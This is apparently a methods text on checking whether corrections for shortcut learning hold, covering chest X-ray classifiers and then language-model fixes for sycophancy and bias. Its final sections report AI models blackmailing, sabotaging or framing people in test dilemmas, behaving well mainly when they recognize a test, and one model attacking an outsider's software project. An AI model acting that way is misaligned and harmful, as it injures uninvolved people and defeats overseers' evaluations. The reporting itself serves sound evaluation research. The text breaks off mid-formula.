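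Each group still needs about 540 images for a three-point margin of error. If each cue conflicts independently in 5% of cases, finding 540 images of one class in which two cues conflict requires searching about 216,000 images of that class, and finding 540 in which three cues conflict requires searching about 4.3 million.

Testers who use paired edits don't have to search for rare combinations of cues, because they can create them from common images. With 540 starting images and five cues, changing each cue separately takes 2,700 edits. Creating every combination would take 31 edits per image, or 16,740 in total.

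Testers who edit one cue at a time and count only changed predictions can miss a failure that appears when several cues change together. Suppose the true signal contributes 1 to the score and two aligned cues contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing either cue lowers the score to 1, which is still positive, so the prediction stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the prediction becomes wrong. Measuring score changes would have revealed the problem, because each single edit lowers the score by 1.6.

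The same thing happened when Alavi trained networks with eight artifacts. A test based on flip rates detected no reliance in three of five runs, because the other seven artifacts kept the prediction the same when one was changed. A test based on score changes detected reliance on all eight.

Measuring score changes can also let testers create fewer combinations of cues. In the four-artifact experiment, adding up the effects of single changes for each image predicted group accuracies almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Testers can therefore edit each cue separately, predict the results for combinations, and check a few of them directly, including the one in which every cue conflicts with the label. Cues in medical images may interact more than these artifacts, which were simple digital overlays that Alavi could add or change exactly.

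## Testing the corrected model at other hospitals

External validation means testing the model on data from an institution that contributed nothing to training, correction or tuning. It exposes the model to artifacts, scanners and patients that nobody chose for the test, whereas cue lists and edited images cover only what testers thought to include. It can provide direct evidence for claim (d), that the model performs well where the artifact's correlation with the label differs, but only if the correlation does differ at the new hospital.

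Other things change at the same time, and each can move the score.

| What differs | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| How often the artifact agrees with the label | Raises or lowers the accuracy of a model that relies on the artifact |
| How common the disease is | Changes the share of alarms that are false, even if the model ranks patients equally well |
| Patients | The disease may be more advanced and easier to see, or less |
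| Equipment | Sharper or blurrier images change the true signal for every model |
| Labelling | Wrong labels make a good model look worse |

The combined effect can even be an improvement. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On the findings each site shared with NIH, the average AUC of a DenseNet-121, a standard image-classification network, fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise is probably due to better labels, since the Hanoi labels were the consensus of five radiologists, while software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports. The Hanoi images also came only from adults and showed only the back-to-front view, which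 may have made them easier to classify.

### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran one of the first external tests of neural networks in radiology. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUC of a DenseNet-121 for each combination of training and test data.

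| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it was no better than the model trained there alone. In roughly 73% of the pairs of sick and healthy patients compared in the pooled AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so a model that distinguishes the hospitals can rank these pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

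Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana came from an inflated internal score, so it doesn't mean that the model became worse at finding pneumonia. The model scored higher there than either single-hospital model, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margin of error is about 0.07.

Zech and colleagues then varied the shortcut directly by drawing five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed from set to set.

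| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal prevalence, the internal and external scores were almost the same. The internal score rose as the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly. The Indiana scores have margins of error of almost 0.1, so the imbalance in prevalence may or may not have lowered them, but it clearly didn't raise them.

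Correcting for one named artifact would not have removed this shortcut. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right, but it could identify the source without them. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences between hospitals can come from image processing or compression that no radiologist would notice. Tissue slides also differ by hospital, as with the colour casts in Camelyon17.

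Departments within a hospital can also have signatures. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used at one hospital could learn to use the scanner to predict pneumonia.

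### COVID-19 X-rays

Many research groups trained COVID-19 detection models on data in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 positive X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Any consistent difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the disease, predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

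The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish data and testing on the original data produced a similar drop, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region and research team.

A loss of performance can have other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues tested some of them. Publications tend to show clear cases of a disease, so the Spanish cases might have been harder by comparison. But the drop remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Using simpler networks didn't eliminate the drop either.

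They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the log-odds for the positive image by 5.63. These figures come from one pair of images, but both changes were much larger than those from almost all of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size.

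Some of the performance that remained in Spain may also have come from shortcuts. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognize a patient's sex and the X-ray view at either site. A model using these cues would keep part of its accuracy in Spain without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that external testing alone may not expose a shortcut.

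Zech and colleagues make the same point about chest drains. Hospitals everywhere use them, so a model that detects drains may score well at each hospital and still miss untreated patients.

### When the shortcut works at the new hospital too

The toy model shows how misleading an overall external score can be. Let q be the share of patients at the new hospital in whom the artifact agrees with the label. The uncorrected model (w = 3) is right in 99.4% of aligned cases and 30.9% of conflicting ones, so its accuracy is

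0.994q + 0.309(1 − q)

The corrected model (w = 0) has an accuracy of 84.1% whatever q is. The two are equal when

q = (0.841 − 0.309) / (0.994 − 0.309) ≈ 0.78

The uncorrected model performs better when agreement is above 78%. The table includes a second difference between hospitals, a blurrier scanner that halves the distance between the classes along the true signal.

| New hospital | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
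|---|---|---|
| 95% agreement, as in training | 96.0% | 84.1% |
| 78% agreement | 84% | 84.1% |
| 50% agreement | 65.1% | 84.1% |
| 95% agreement, blurrier scanner | 93.6% | 69.1% |
| 50% agreement, blurrier scanner | 56.8% | 69.1% |

At a hospital with 95% agreement and a blurrier scanner, the uncorrected model loses only two points and the corrected one loses 15. The corrected model loses more because it depends entirely on the signal that the scanner blurs. The artifact has no effect on it, so the correction worked, although the scores alone would suggest that it had failed and that the uncorrected model was more robust. An external score, good or poor, therefore doesn't show whether the shortcut is gone.

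External accuracy can also be higher after a partial correction than after a full one. At 78% agreement, a model with w = 1 scores about 88%, four points more than either the uncorrected or the fully corrected model. The best weight at any hospital is ln(q/(1 − q)), here about 1.3. Choosing the correction with the highest accuracy at that hospital would therefore leave some of the shortcut in place.

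Separating the aligned and conflicting cases removes the dependence on q. The uncorrected model's accuracy in each group is the same at any hospital with the original scanner, and falls to 97.7% on aligned cases and 15.9% on conflicting cases with the blurrier one. The corrected model's accuracy is the same in both groups, at 84.1% with the original scanner and 69.1% with the blurrier one. With either scanner, the gap between the groups shows reliance on the artifact, while the blur changes the general level of accuracy.

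### Fairness corrections at new sites

The largest body of evidence on whether corrections carry over to other hospitals concerns patient attributes rather than objects in the image. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using standard training and five alternatives meant to reduce bias or improve generalization. They tested the models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They define the fairness gap as the difference between two patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error, usually a missed disease.

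In tests on the Boston data, models with standard training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training, which penalizes a network if another classifier can predict age from its features, closed this gap with little change in AUC.

The improvement in fairness didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models with a higher AUC in Boston consistently had a higher AUC elsewhere, but their fairness gaps were less predictable. For effusions and age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations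 and only weakly positive in three more.

A gap between groups at a new site doesn't prove that a shortcut has returned. Yang and colleagues moved an uncorrected model from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, it classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. The cause could be a shortcut, but it could also be a difference in the patients, the severity of their diseases or the labels.

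Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model using only the original data. Choosing models whose features contained the least information about the patient attribute led to smaller gaps at the new sites, on average, than choosing models with the smallest gap in Boston. This is a reason to take claim (c), erasure, more seriously when a model will be used at other hospitals. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. The comparison covered 42 settings, and a rank-sum test with 42 observations on each side can't give a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. The test probably counted repeated resamples of the same settings as separate observations.

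Other corrections have carried over to another hospital. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced a network's last layer with a classifier built from many small decision trees and trained it on images chosen partly because the model was uncertain about them. Performance differences between sexes, age groups and races shrank in both the Stanford and Boston data. One pair of hospitals can't establish how often this happens.

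### Heart scans: a correction with nothing left to correct

Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) compared a generic correction with one aimed at a known cause in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*. Their networks outlined the heart's chambers and muscle in MRI scans. To create a strong bias, they trained the networks on scans from 4,221 White and 15 Black participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

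One correction, oversampling, showed the network scans of Black participants as often as those of White participants. The other cropped the image around the heart, because an earlier finding was that the bias came mainly from parts of the image outside it. One network located the heart, and a second outlined it in the cropped image. The external test used 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London. The table gives the median Dice score, which measures overlap with an expert's outline and is 1 for a perfect match.

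| Method | UK Biobank: White / Black | Gap | St Thomas': White / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.896 / 0.846 | 0.050 | 0.886 / 0.879 | 0.007 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 / 0.891 | 0.003 | 0.885 / 0.872 | 0.012 |
| Cropping | 0.959 / 0.937 | 0.021 | 0.917 / 0.903 | 0.014 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 / 0.941 | 0.016 | 0.928 / 0.920 | 0.008 |

Oversampling almost eliminated the gap between the two groups in UK Biobank but didn't help at the hospital. Cropping raised accuracy for both groups in both datasets. A correction aimed at the cause may therefore transfer better to new data than a generic one, as Lee and colleagues suggest.

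The table supports them on accuracy but can't support them on bias, because the uncorrected model had no significant gap at St Thomas'. Its gap was 0.007, with a margin of error of about ±0.015 given only 30 White and 54 Black patients. There was little bias to remove, and none of the corrections reduced the gap. A tester who ran only the corrected models would have seen small gaps and credited the corrections for them.

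The high internal scores for cropping should also be interpreted with some caution. Lee and colleagues intended cropping with the expert's outline as an upper bound, but in UK Biobank it scored only 0.917 and 0.888, lower than cropping with the first network's outline. They suggest that the network's larger crops kept useful context. At St Thomas', the expert's outline gave the better results, as expected.

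### Chest drains in external cohorts

The closest external test of an artifact correction comes from Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*. They gave clinicians an AI coding agent that trains image classifiers on request. One clinician asked for a pneumothorax detector and warned that the model might learn to detect chest drains. The NIH training images had no drain labels, so the agent first trained a drain detector on a smaller dataset and used its predictions as labels. It then balanced the training data across the four combinations of drain and disease, added adversarial training against the drain, and applied two general techniques to discourage overconfidence.

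After the correction, the partial correlation between the model's predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07 on NIH test images. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no role. Both results suggest that the model relied much less on drains.

For the external cohorts, the main measure was the AUC among patients without a drain.

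| Cohort | Without the correction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR (Hanoi) | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

SIIM-ACR is a doubtful external test for a model trained at NIH. Yang and colleagues list both datasets as from Bethesda, Maryland, with almost the same distribution of age and sex. The Hanoi and Nagoya results are more convincing, and the gains there are larger.

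These gains show that the model got better at detecting the disease, but they don't show that it stopped relying on drains. In the toy model, the artifact adds the same amount to the score of every patient who has it. Among patients without a drain, that contribution is constant and can't affect their ranking, so the AUC is 0.92 both before and after correction. If the real model had only stopped adding points for drains, its AUC in this group would not have changed, but it rose by almost 0.2 in Nagoya. The new training must therefore have taught the model more about the disease itself or taught it to ignore something else. Balancing the data could have done this, since it forces the model to find cases without drains. The general techniques could have too, and they would have helped even if drains had never been a problem. Training a sham version with those techniques but without the drain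 labels would distinguish the two explanations.

The drain labels are another weak point. The detector found every drain in its NIH test set, but nobody checked its predictions at the other hospitals. If it missed unfamiliar drains in Nagoya, some treated patients would have been in the drain-free group. That would probably have helped the uncorrected model, so the true gain could be larger than reported.

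The corrected model's user guide, which the agent wrote, gives a sensitivity of 68% for images without a drain and 55% for images with one. The correction may have gone too far, so that the model now treats a drain as evidence against a pneumothorax. The lower sensitivity could also arise because drains shrink a pneumothorax, which makes it harder to see. Erasing the drains from those images and measuring sensitivity again would help distinguish between these explanations.

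### Designing the comparison

1. Fix the weights and decision thresholds of the uncorrected, corrected and sham-corrected models, then run all of them at the original hospital and at the new one. The uncorrected model shows whether the new hospital poses the original problem at all.
2. Label the artifact by hand at the new hospital, without looking at any model's output, and calculate how often it agrees with the diagnosis.
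3. Within the patients who have the artifact, and within those who don't, compute the AUC. Then compare false-alarm rates and sensitivity between the two strata at a fixed threshold.
4. Measure ranking and calibration separately.
5. Paste local specimens of the artifact into local images and measure the flip rate again.
6. Repeat the comparison at several hospitals, including some where the artifact is a poor guide to the diagnosis.

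For artifacts without an outline, such as brightness or sharpness, a classifier can do the labelling in the second step. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one such property. If a sharpness detector can tell the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, sharpness is available there as a shortcut. The test found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. Sharpness would therefore not inflate a model's result in an external test on any of those three.

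The AUC within a stratum doesn't measure how the artifact shifts the model's decisions, so the third step also compares the strata. Suppose the uncorrected model raises false alarms in 45% of disease-free patients with a drain and 10% of those without, and the corrected model does so in 14% and 11%. The gap has fallen from 35 percentage points to 3. The remaining 3 points may not come from the drain, since patients with drains may be sicker in other ways. The pasting test in the fifth step helps to check whether the drain is the cause.

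Calibration, or how closely predicted risks match actual ones, can fail at a new hospital even when the model still ranks patients well. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 of Chapagai and colleagues still ranked patients well for fluid in the lungs (AUC 0.83), but at the threshold set with NIH data, its sensitivity for this condition fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. The threshold caused most of this drop, but someone who looked only at sensitivity might blame a shortcut or a damaging correction. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the calibration slope, which should be 1, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4.

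A change in prevalence alone can make an unchanged model look unreliable. The corrected toy model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84.1%. When half the patients are sick, 84% of its alarms are correct, but when 5% are sick, only 22% of its alarms are correct. Its AUC is 0.92 at both prevalences. The remedy is to reset the threshold on a local sample, which must be separate from the local test set.

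Testing at several hospitals is more informative than testing at one because the artifact's agreement with the label will vary among them. Accuracy that rises with agreement is a sign that the model relies on the artifact. At agreement rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, the uncorrected toy model scores 65.1%, 78.8% and 92.5%, while the corrected one stays at 84.1%. In practice, scanners and patients vary too, so a trend across three hospitals could easily be due to chance, and the comparison within each hospital should count more.

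The number of hospitals also limits how far the result generalizes. If a model passes at three randomly chosen hospitals, the share of hospitals where it would fail could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. If it passes at ten, the upper limit falls to 26%. Testing more images from the same three hospitals wouldn't lower the 63% limit.

### One external test or repeated local ones

Yang and colleagues argue that developers can't guarantee at the time of testing that a model will be fair in a new setting, so hospitals should continuously monitor its performance, both overall and for each patient group. When they wrote in 2023, developers in the United States assessed their own products, and the approval process didn't require a test on outside data. The failures at individual sites support their argument. Nobody at NIH could have known what threshold Stanford would need, and when a hospital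 buys a new scanner for one department, the images may carry a new signature that a model can learn or react to.

A single external test has advantages over local checks. An independent group can design it once, with hand-labelled artifacts and enough conflicting cases, and every buyer can compare products on the same data. A small hospital may see only a few untreated pneumothoraces a year and would need decades to collect the 540 cases that give a three-point margin. Frequent testing also makes false alarms likely. If a hospital tests an unchanged model every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

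A model that relies on the shortcut can even score better in local validation. If the presence or absence of a drain matches the diagnosis in 95% of a hospital's archived X-rays, the uncorrected model will score higher on a simple local accuracy test, however often the hospital repeats it. A local test therefore has to measure accuracy separately for patients with and without drains, just as an external test does.

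A large external comparison at several sites shows better than a local test whether the correction ended the model's reliance on the shortcut, because it can include enough conflicting cases. A hospital then needs a smaller local sample to set the threshold, check calibration and look for obvious failures, and should repeat these checks when its scanners, software or patient mix change. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, recommends both external validation and local testing. It reports that models lost up to 24% in specificity at other institutions, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. A shifted threshold can produce that pattern, and a modest local sample is enough to detect it.

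Between these checks, a hospital can monitor signals that need no labels, but they are weak. Chapagai and colleagues found that a model's confidence was the most reliable signal of an error. In Hanoi, 56.6% of their DenseNet-121's positive findings were wrong, and keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%. Checking whether the heatmap fell on the chest added almost nothing, and a rule fitted at NIH made error detection worse in Hanoi. Confidence is also a poor way to detect shortcuts, because a model that relies on drains will be most confident when one is visible.

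## Testing whether a behavioral fix in a language model holds

Language models have faults that resemble shortcuts. A sycophantic model agrees with users even when they are wrong, and a biased one may rate job applicants partly by race. Developers try to fix such behaviour with extra instructions, further training or edits to the model's activations. Most tests for image classifiers have a counterpart for these fixes, but each counterpart has a difficulty that is less severe with images.

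| Test for an image classifier | Counterpart for a language model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the artifact | Add or remove a cue in the prompt | Changing the cue can change what the prompt means |
| Try unfamiliar designs of the artifact | Reword the prompt and try related cues | There is no complete list of wordings |
| Compare predicted classes | Compare written answers | Two different answers can both be right |
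| Test at other hospitals | Test in situations unlike those used for the fix | The model may recognize the test |

### Cues that testers can't cut out

An unwanted cue in a CV is tied to the rest of the text, whereas testers can paint over a coloured patch in an image without touching the mole beside it. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore built pairs of texts, including CVs, from an explicit model of which facts influence which. When they change one fact about a person, they also update the facts that depend on it, and a language model then writes the new text.

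Suppose that changing an applicant's age from 30 to 50 also adds 15 years of experience, and the model's rating rises by 10 points. That could be a gain of 14 points for the experience and a penalty of 4 for age. Changing only the date of birth would isolate the penalty, but it would also create a 50-year-old with a strangely short career, which might lower the rating for another reason. Testers therefore need both pairs of applicants that differ only in date of birth and pairs in which experience changes with age.

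Toker and colleagues found that some commercial models, such as GPT-4o, barely changed their predictions when a person's demographic details changed. They suggest this is because the developers trained the models against bias. The result supports claim (a), that the cue no longer changes outputs on the inputs tested, but all the texts came from one artificial process.

With open-ended answers, testers also have to decide when two answers count as the same. "USA" and "America" mean the same thing, so a program that counts them as different answers will report changes that didn't happen. Refusals also need their own category. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models ambiguous questions about people from different social groups. The correct answer was that the text didn't give enough information, but the models often refused to answer. A refusal contains no stereotype, so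 if testers count only stereotyped answers, a fix that merely makes a model refuse more often will look like a success.

### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the model gets the same question with and without the cue. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used multiple-choice questions and seven kinds of cue. The cues include a wrong answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and a wrong answer that the model had supposedly given earlier.

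The study tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. For each model, the study kept only the questions the model answered correctly without the cue, then separated those on which it switched to the cue's answer ("flipped") from those on which it stayed correct ("resisted"). In an injection test on images, the share that flipped is called the induced error.

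To correct the models, they found a direction by subtracting the mean activation on prompts where the model resisted the cue from the mean on prompts where it gave in. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations just before the model answered. The direction is built like a pattern-CAV, but both sets of prompts contained the cue, so it represents giving in to the cue rather than the cue's presence. They tested the correction on questions from different datasets than those used to find the direction.

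A stronger edit restores more answers but also breaks more. For each model, Gupta and colleagues chose the strength that restored the most flipped answers while keeping at least 90% of the resisted ones correct. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of questions that the cue must flip before the edit repairs more answers than it breaks.

| Model | Flipped answers restored | Restored by a random direction | Resisted answers lost | Break-even flip share |
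|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 4.7% | 5.2% | 21% |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 1.6% | 7.2% | 31% |
| Gemma | 14.6% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 14% |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 1.5% | 9.6% | 42% |
| Llama | 7.4% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 33% |

The direction clearly affects the answers, since it restored at least four times as many as a random direction did. But it left 80% to 93% of the induced errors uncorrected. Before instruction training, cues flipped OLMo's answers to 5.3% of the questions it could answer. After the first stage of that training, they flipped 57.7%. Restoring 15.7% of those flipped answers would lower the rate to about 49%, closing about a sixth of the gap between the two rates.

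The edit also breaks some correct answers on questions without a cue. When the cue was removed from the same questions, the edited models kept 94% to 98% of their correct answers, compared with 99% for a random direction. Suppose one question in ten carries a cue, and the cue flips the model's answer on half of those. With OLMo's figures, the edit would repair 0.8% of all answers but break 0.4% on resisted questions and another 1.8% to 5.4% on questions without a cue, so overall accuracy would fall. The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the test left out questions that the models got wrong without a cue, and the edit might correct some of those by luck. Gupta and colleagues suggest applying the edit only when a detector finds a cue, which would break fewer correct answers but would let through any cue the detector misses.

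The 90% rule also limited how many answers the edit restored. Llama recovered 29.2% of them at the strength that restored the most, compared with 7.4% under the rule. Readers can therefore tell little about how good a fix is from the share restored unless they also know the edit's strength and side effects.

Across the strengths that Gupta and colleagues tried, the edit reduced how often the model gave the cue's answer by up to 42 percentage points. Testers should report both this fall and the rise in correct answers, because a model can switch from the cue's answer to another wrong one.

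Related cues need separate tests, just as several artifacts in one image do. A user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer both anchor the model to a wrong letter, yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.40 in four of the models and −0.25 in Llama. Correcting for one cue with the other's direction helped, but less than using the cue's own direction. In Llama, the other cue's direction restored 21.9% of the answers on average, compared with 29.2% for the cue's own.

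A fix for one fault can make another worse. Huang and colleagues added instructions that warned models against biased reasoning. On opinion questions, the warnings raised position independence by 40.5 points. This score is 100% when a model's choices don't favour the first option. On problems that involve judging probabilities or past costs, the same kind of warning lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

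All of Gupta and colleagues' models had to answer with a single letter. In a small trial where the models reasoned in writing first, the direction was much weaker and nearly perpendicular to the original one. A fix that passes a single-letter test therefore needs testing again on a model that reasons before it answers.

### Biases that survive rewording

A model may favour one answer only when a request is worded a certain way. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, using requests that have many valid answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly". They use "bias" to mean repeating one valid answer, a milder fault than flattery or discrimination.

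They put each of 4,442 requests to a model 30 times in its direct form, then once in each of 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. The direct rate, DR, is the share of direct replies that give the most common answer. The framed rate, FR, is the share of replies in the everyday situations that give that same answer. The depth of the bias is

π = DR · FR

A request counts as biased if DR is above 0.65. The bias is deep if π is also above 0.40, and shallow otherwise. For example, Olmo-3-7B answered "Monarch" to every direct butterfly request and to 93% of the reworded ones, which is a deep bias. It answered "42" to 73% of direct requests for a random number but only 13% of the reworded ones, which is a shallow bias.

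Vo and colleagues then tried two fixes on this model. One was an automated search for better standing instructions, and the other was fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on 60 of the requests, each paired with many different valid answers.

| Version | Deep | Shallow | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.8% | 25.0% | 64.2% |
| New instructions | 9.2% | 19.2% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.3% | 14.7% | 79.0% |

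Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove than shallow ones. The results for the new instructions fit this conclusion, since the instructions removed 23% of the shallow biases and 15% of the deep ones. But fine-tuning removed about the same share of each overall, 41% of the shallow biases and 42% of the deep ones. It cut shallow biases by more percentage points (10.3 versus 4.5) because there were more of them to begin with.

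The totals also don't show how many requests moved between categories. Fine-tuning left about 200 fewer deep biases and 457 fewer shallow ones. If 100 of the deep biases had turned into shallow ones, and no other request had become biased, then 557 of the original 1,110 shallow biases (50%) would have disappeared, compared with 21% of the deep ones, and the conclusion would hold for fine-tuning too. Comparing each request's category before and after the fix would settle this. Running the unmodified model a second time would show how many requests change category by chance.

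The categories can also make a failed fix look successful, because a request counts as unbiased once its direct rate falls to 0.65, even if its framed rate stays high. Suppose fine-tuning lowered "Monarch" from 100% to 60% of direct replies but left it at 93% of replies to reworded requests. The request would move from "deep" to "no bias", although most users would still get the same butterfly. This could easily happen here, because the fine-tuning used only the direct wording and the search for instructions aimed to lower the direct rate. Testers should therefore report the framed rate separately, before and after the fix.

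### Tests unlike the training

Realistic details can bring back a bias that a fix seemed to have removed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen job applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race and gender. Instructions against discrimination eliminated the bias when the prompt was simple. The bias returned when the prompt also included a real company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. A tester who used only the simple prompts would have approved the fix, even though an employer's prompts would be more like the realistic ones.

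Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into the same problem with harmful behaviour. One of its tests places a model in fictional dilemmas where it can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved on this test. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

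| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but it also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored almost the same on the test, but they differed in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues ran this audit on situations unlike the training examples. Training on dilemmas similar to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained to give advice did best on the audit's overall measure, although the largest set of similar dilemmas contained about 28 times as much data as the advice set.

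Training on cases like the test is like correcting an image classifier with the same few patches that testers later paste in. A low score on the test then no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison between versions of Sonnet 4 is better evidence.

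The quality of the advice mattered as much as its topic. As a final step, a model rewrote the training answers to match Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of 1%. Two training sets can therefore fit the same short description and have very different effects, so testers have to evaluate the trained model rather than rely on its developers' description of the fix.

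Another limit of Claude's earlier safety training was that good behaviour depended partly on the AI's name. In a paired test by Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in one of the scenarios had a different name than when it was called Claude. Testers should vary the model's name and role, and also the tools it can use, since Anthropic had earlier relied mostly on conversations without tools to train its models to behave safely.

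A model's earlier training can also change how a fix generalizes. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. A fix that holds in one model therefore needs testing again in another, even if the fine-tuning data are the same.

Kutasov and colleagues' audit covers more situations than the original test, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it doesn't cover. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models from one company.

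### When the model recognizes the test

A language model can behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The evaluation itself is then the artifact, present in every test and absent in ordinary use. No test measures what the model does when it doesn't detect one, so the dangerous case is missing, as it was in the skin-lesion archive, which had no malignant lesions with patches.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The person had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often models do this. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the trials. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3%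 for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic's newer models also suspected a test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of trials, although it identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Anthropic may have made the newer models safer, and they may recognize tests better simply because they are more capable. Or they may behave well because they recognize the test, and would attack as Mythos 5 did if they didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

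Some arithmetic narrows the second reading. Let r be the share of trials in which the model recognizes the test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and when it doesn't. The overall rate is

r·m₁ + (1 − r)·m₀

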